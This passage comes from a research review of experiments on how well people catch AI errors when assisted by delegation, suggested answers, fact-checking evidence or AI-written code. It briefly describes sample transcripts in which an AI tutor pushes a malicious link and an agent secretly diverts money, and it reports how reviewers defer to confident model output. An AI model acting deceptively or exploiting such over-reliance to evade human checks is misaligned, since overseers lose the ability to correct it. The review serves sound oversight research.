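4. A person answers the flagged subtasks and may override any of the other answers.
5. The model combines all the answers into a final one.

One of the questions asks who won the presidential election in the year Nancy Pelosi was born. The model could split this into the year of birth and the winner of that year's election. If it gave 1940 as the year of birth with a confidence of 0.6, a person would look up the date, and the model would then add that Roosevelt won in 1940.

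People can answer small questions quickly and without special knowledge. But the model decides which questions to ask, which ones people need to answer, and what to conclude from the answers. If it is highly confident in a wrong answer to one of these questions, the error goes through unless a person chooses to check it.

### Small gains and a question that disappeared

Xu and colleagues tried delegation on 191 questions where the model was least confident, usually the bottom 10% of each dataset. They used 69 to set up their methods and 122 for testing. The questions came from FACTS Search (factual questions that need web searches), QuALITY (questions about long stories), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), and three deception datasets. In the deception datasets, people read a transcript and decide whether an AI assistant behaved suspiciously.

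The table gives the number of correct majority answers in the test. The last column also covers pilot rounds.

| Dataset | Questions | People alone | With delegation | Model alone | Subtasks sent to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Search | 20 | 9 | 11 | 6 | 49% |
| QuALITY | 16 | 6 | 10 | 10 | 0.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 33% |
| BIG-Bench (reasoning puzzles) | 46 | 13 | 12 | 12 | 23% |
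| GPQA Diamond | 12 | 6 | 1 | 4 | 21% |
| Deception, three datasets | 17 | 9 | 0 | 14 | 2% to 13% |
| All | 122 | 43 | 36 | 46 | 20% |

Xu and colleagues highlight gains over unassisted people of 10 percentage points on FACTS Search, 25 on QuALITY and 18 on Humanity's Last Exam. These amount to two, four and two questions. Across all 122 questions, delegation was less accurate than either people alone or the model alone. A rule that kept the model's answer when the model's confidence was high enough, and otherwise used the delegated answer, got 48 right, two more than the model alone.

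According to the researchers, delegation helps when a question breaks into independent parts. FACTS Search fits this explanation well. Nearly half of its subtasks went to people, who could look each one up, and the combined answers beat both the people and the model. In the two successes on Humanity's Last Exam, about a note in a Scarlatti sonata and the permeability of a textile, people also had something specific to search for.

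QuALITY is much weaker evidence. Its 30 questions produced about 208 subtasks, only one of which went to a person. Xu and colleagues suggest that the list of subtasks helped by focusing attention on the right passages. But the final score was exactly the same as the model's own, so a simpler explanation is that people mostly passed on what the model had written. If so, the gain shows that the model reads long stories better than hurried people do, which could be tested without delegation.

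The paper's introduction describes the deception results as a gain of zero, but its detailed results show that all 17 final answers were wrong. Someone guessing yes or no would do that badly about once in 131,000 attempts, so the method must have failed in some consistent way. When the researchers read the subtasks, they found that nobody had been asked whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. In one transcript, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. The model split this into ten subtasks about weeds, groundcover plants and keeping cats away. In another, an agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account, and the model produced 14 subtasks about spreadsheet columns and payments, none of which went to a person.

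This is the sceptics' objection in a very concrete form. People could have answered every gardening question correctly and still missed the malicious link.

Relying on the model's confidence also let errors through. On some GPQA questions, the model answered every part with a confidence of at least 0.9, no part went to people, and the final answer was wrong. (The fall on GPQA may look larger than it was, because the correct option always came first and unassisted people chose the first option more often there than elsewhere.) On the deception datasets, the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. In a wider test of 952 questions, a rule based on confidence sent whole questions to people. It sent them only nine of the 85 questions that people got right and the model got wrong.

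### How an average can hide lost corrections

Shi and colleagues ran a much larger test, with 3,957 questions from eight datasets, 416 people and 35,613 judgements. Three people answered each question without help, three with a short list of suggested answers from Sonnet, and three with an iterative version of delegation run by Gemini. Gemini answers each subtask several times and uses the share of answers that agree as its confidence. After a person responds, Gemini can split the unresolved parts again or combine the results so far, and the person reviews the final answer. Gemini also explains why each subtask matters, which should help people keep the original question in mind.

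With iterative delegation, the accuracy of the majority answer rose from 62.5% to 64.5%. People's accuracy rose by 11.5 points on the questions Gemini had answered correctly when it worked alone, but fell from 36.2% to 21.8% on the questions it had got wrong.

Both can be true because the overall figure is a weighted average:

overall accuracy = share the model gets right × people's accuracy there + share the model gets wrong × people's accuracy there

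The published figures imply that Gemini was wrong on about 37% of the questions. Out of every 1,000, the results come to roughly this:

| Gemini working alone | Questions | People correct without help | People correct with delegation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 634 | 493 | 565 | +72 |
| Wrong | 366 | 132 | 80 | −52 |
| All | 1,000 | 625 | 645 | +20 |

Assisted people gained 72 correct answers on questions that Gemini had already answered correctly, so a developer could have used Gemini's answers without asking anyone. They lost 52 on questions that Gemini got wrong, where only people could have supplied the correction. Someone who always knew whether to trust Gemini or the people would get 766 questions right with unassisted people, but 714 with assisted people.

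Average accuracy becomes even less informative about whether people catch errors as models improve. If the two effects stayed the same and a model was wrong on only 5% of questions, delegation would raise people's average accuracy by about 10 points (0.95 × 11.5 − 0.05 × 14.4). A developer who tracked only that average would probably keep the tool, even though people using it would correct 40% fewer of the model's errors.

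In practice nobody always knows which source to trust, so part of this loss is theoretical. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and sources. Even when they chose the best rule for each combination after seeing the test results, they did slightly worse on average than if they had used the better of the two sources. When they combined Gemini with individual people, accuracy was 0.5 points lower with delegation than without it, which could easily be chance. So the evidence that people corrected fewer errors is stronger than the evidence that this made a combined system worse.

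These comparisons are also observational. The researchers collected data for the three conditions in separate studies and had no record of assigning people to them at random. Some groups were also small, such as the 11 people who worked without help on one dataset of robot tasks, compared with 43 who worked with delegation. But a less able group would probably do worse whether the model was right or wrong. Here, accuracy rose where the model was right and fell where it was wrong, as it would if people were following the model. Sonnet's suggestions had the same effect. People's accuracy rose by 7.3 points where Sonnet was right and fell from 36.7% to 20.6% where Sonnet was wrong.

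Small details of data handling can also create a false benefit. On CulturalBench, a test of cultural knowledge, the researchers' software at first rejected 25.8% of the unassisted answers because of their formatting, but almost none of the answers given with delegation. These rejections accounted for most of delegation's apparent advantage on the dataset until the researchers fixed the problem.

### What people saw when they went wrong

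On CulturalBench, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the subtasks, and in 86.5% of sessions it left none blank. Delegation is meant to leave people the parts that the model can't do, but here they mostly reviewed the model's answers, which makes it easy to agree with them.

In one task, people chose the better of two replies to a question about whether music can have bad effects on hormones. The replies made the same four points, but reply A ended by asking whether these resembled what the user had seen in a movie. Without help, all three people chose A, as had the person in the original conversation. With delegation, Gemini had already answered that the user's prompt didn't mention a movie, that A contained an irrelevant reference, and that B was better overall, each with 100% confidence. All three people chose B. Gemini's first answer was correct, but it may have misled them, because the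 movie may well have come up earlier in the conversation, which neither Gemini nor the people could see.

Another task asked for a Danish film director born exactly 60 years after a certain Danish film producer and 24 years after a certain singer. The answer was Nicolas Winding Refn, which Gemini had found when working alone. The interface showed subtasks instead of that answer, with a different producer filled in for each person. One person received a producer born in 1909 and wrongly answered Thomas Vinterberg, and the other two gave two other wrong directors. Refn had appeared in the first person's session as a possibility with 60% confidence, but he was dismissed in a later round of subtasks.

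Some of the lost corrections concerned safety. Shi and colleagues asked people whether a household robot should carry out a plan or refuse. On detailed plans that were unsafe, people answered correctly 89.7% of the time without help, 84.9% with delegation and 81.2% with Sonnet's suggestions. With help, they got better at approving safe plans, so the help seems to have made them more permissive.

### Showing evidence without a verdict

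The best result for assisted people comes from fact-checking. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, used 1,918 sentences from Gemini's replies to users. For each sentence, an AI fact-checker searched the web, collected quotations, wrote out its reasoning and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times, and its confidence was the share of usable attempts that agreed. Its verdicts were right 87.7% of the time. People without AI help were right 75.1% of the time, or 80.6% when several people voted.

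However, people did better than the fact-checker on the difficult sentences. On the 280 where its confidence was 62% or lower, the fact-checker scored 60.5% and a vote among people scored 71.3%. Using people's votes for those sentences and the fact-checker for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

Jain and colleagues then tested what kind of help people should get on those 280 sentences. They compared one unassisted group with nine groups that saw different parts of the fact-checker's work. Average accuracy clearly improved only when people saw the search results and quotations without the reasoning, verdict or confidence. That group was right 73.3% of the time, compared with 69.3% for the unassisted group.

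| What people saw | Accuracy where the fact-checker was right | Accuracy where it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | significantly below 61.5% |

People who saw everything did best when the fact-checker was right, but they also accepted its mistakes, which cancelled out the benefit. When the fact-checker was wrong, people who saw only the evidence did about as well as unassisted people. This may be because a person can read the same passage as the fact-checker and draw a better conclusion.

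When people saw evidence and voted, the combined system reached 91.3% accuracy, making about 69 fewer wrong verdicts on the 1,918 sentences than the fact-checker alone. It had reached 89.3% with unassisted people, but some of the improvement may come from practice, because the unassisted votes came from an earlier round and people from that round could take part again.

In a final round, evidence no longer helped people on the difficult sentences, and showing the verdicts, reasoning and confidence now lowered their overall accuracy. Unassisted people had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% across all the sentences. The original gain may also have been due to chance. If none of the nine forms of help had any effect, and the comparisons were independent, at least one would still look as good as this about 19% of the time. The harm from showing verdicts is better supported, because it appeared in several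 of Jain and colleagues' groups and fits what Shi and colleagues found with other tasks and models.

This suggests that in recursive critique, the form of a critique matters as well as its accuracy. A checker can examine the faulty line if the critique quotes it, but is left to follow a critique that consists mainly of a verdict, such as "the proof is wrong, with 95% confidence". None of these experiments compared the two kinds of critique directly.

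### When checking misses the defect

People might do better if they could test the model's work themselves. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave each of 36 programmers six short Python tasks and an AI agent to write the code. On two tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, meaning it broke one of the requirements but passed the automatic checks. The programmers knew those checks covered only basic functions. They could read the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

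They fixed the defect in 28 of 71 attempts. Carelessness doesn't explain most of the failures, since almost everyone did some extra checking:

| Stage | Attempts that reached it |
|---|---|
| Did at least one check beyond the automatic ones | 65 |
| Tested a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Two more programmers fixed the defect without going through all these stages.

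One task was to add up a member's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this, nor would testing a cancelled charge. But anyone who tested a charge followed by an equal refund would see the error, because the balance should be zero.

The largest drop, from 65 to 40, came when programmers had to decide what to test, which a good critic could do for them. Once programmers had produced revealing evidence, they recognised the defect in 30 of 35 cases and misread the evidence in the other five. This fits the idea that judging a specific flaw is easier than finding it, though the comparison makes judging look a little easier than it is, because the people who thought of the right test were probably the better programmers.

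The programmers' confidence was a poor warning that they had missed the defect. In 79% of the attempts that missed it, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was a better indicator, averaging 10.8 minutes when they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes when they didn't.

A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. When the silent defect came straight after a task on which the agent's code had failed the checks, programmers fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When they completed one task with correct code in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so it is suggestive at best. If the effect is real, it is a problem for checking good models, because people see long runs of correct work between failures.

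The study had no group that worked without an agent, so it doesn't show that using one made the programmers worse at finding defects. The researchers also planted the defects, and some were much harder than others. Programmers fixed 75% of those in the billing task but only 8% of those in another task. The result still shows that a short piece of work, a list of requirements and the freedom to run tests are not enough to make checking reliable.

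### Changes that researchers have tested

The experiments used different questions and measures, so the effect sizes below are only roughly comparable. Each figure is the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, between people who had help and people who had none.

| Help | Where the model was right | Where the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results and quotations only (Jain and colleagues) | +8.0 | +2.5 |
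| Two suggested answers with explanations (Xu and colleagues) | +17.4 | +5.3 |
| Up to three suggested answers in random order (Shi and colleagues) | +7.3 | −16.1 |
| Subtask delegation (Xu and colleagues) | −7.7 | +1.2 |
| Iterative subtask delegation (Shi and colleagues) | +11.5 | −14.4 |

The three positive figures in the last column are all small enough to be due to chance. Evidence without a verdict and two suggested answers were the only kinds of help that clearly raised accuracy where the model was right without lowering it where the model was wrong.

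The two suggested answers may look harmless only because people's accuracy was already too low to fall much. Without help, people were right on 19.3% of the questions the model got wrong. When shown the model's two suggestions on those questions, they adopted one 61% of the time, and were less accurate when they did than when they rejected both.

Xu and colleagues say that delegation avoided over-reliance because people did not see the model's answers, but elsewhere they describe an interface that displayed an answer beside every subtask. So we can't tell from their result whether hiding the answers would help. Researchers could test this by giving two randomly assigned groups the same subtasks and showing the answers to only one group.

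Hiding the model's confidence is not enough to make people catch its errors. Shi and colleagues showed people up to three suggested answers in shuffled order, without confidence scores. When the model's top-ranked answer was wrong but another on the list was right, people who chose from the list picked the correct answer only 11% of the time on a deception dataset and 16% when comparing replies. Choosing at random would have succeeded at least a third of the time. Either the written explanations revealed which answer the model ranked highest, or the same features of the question misled both the model and the people.

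Jain and colleagues also showed one group an argument that the sentence was accurate and an argument that it wasn't. This avoided over-reliance but didn't improve accuracy even where the fact-checker was right, so people may have ignored both arguments. Neither side replied to the other, so the result is weak evidence about longer debates. Every version of the interface warned people that the material could be misleading, but those who saw the full output still relied on it too much.

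Other ideas are still proposals. Shi and colleagues suggest asking people for their own judgement before showing them any advice, a practice that has reduced over-reliance in other settings. Xu and colleagues suggest telling the model what kind of task it is splitting, so that for a deception task it generates a question about whether the assistant's behaviour matches its stated goal. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend deliberate pauses and rotating staff, because people who repeatedly approve an agent's requests stop paying close attention to them.

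The most important missing test is whether people catch errors the model makes with high confidence. Jain and colleagues measured the benefit of evidence only on sentences where the fact-checker had low confidence, and their system accepted its high-confidence verdicts without human review. Delegation has the same gap because people answer only the parts where the model has low confidence. A developer could begin to test this by also giving people a random sample of the high-confidence answers, with the evidence but not the verdict, and counting how many of the model's errors they correct.
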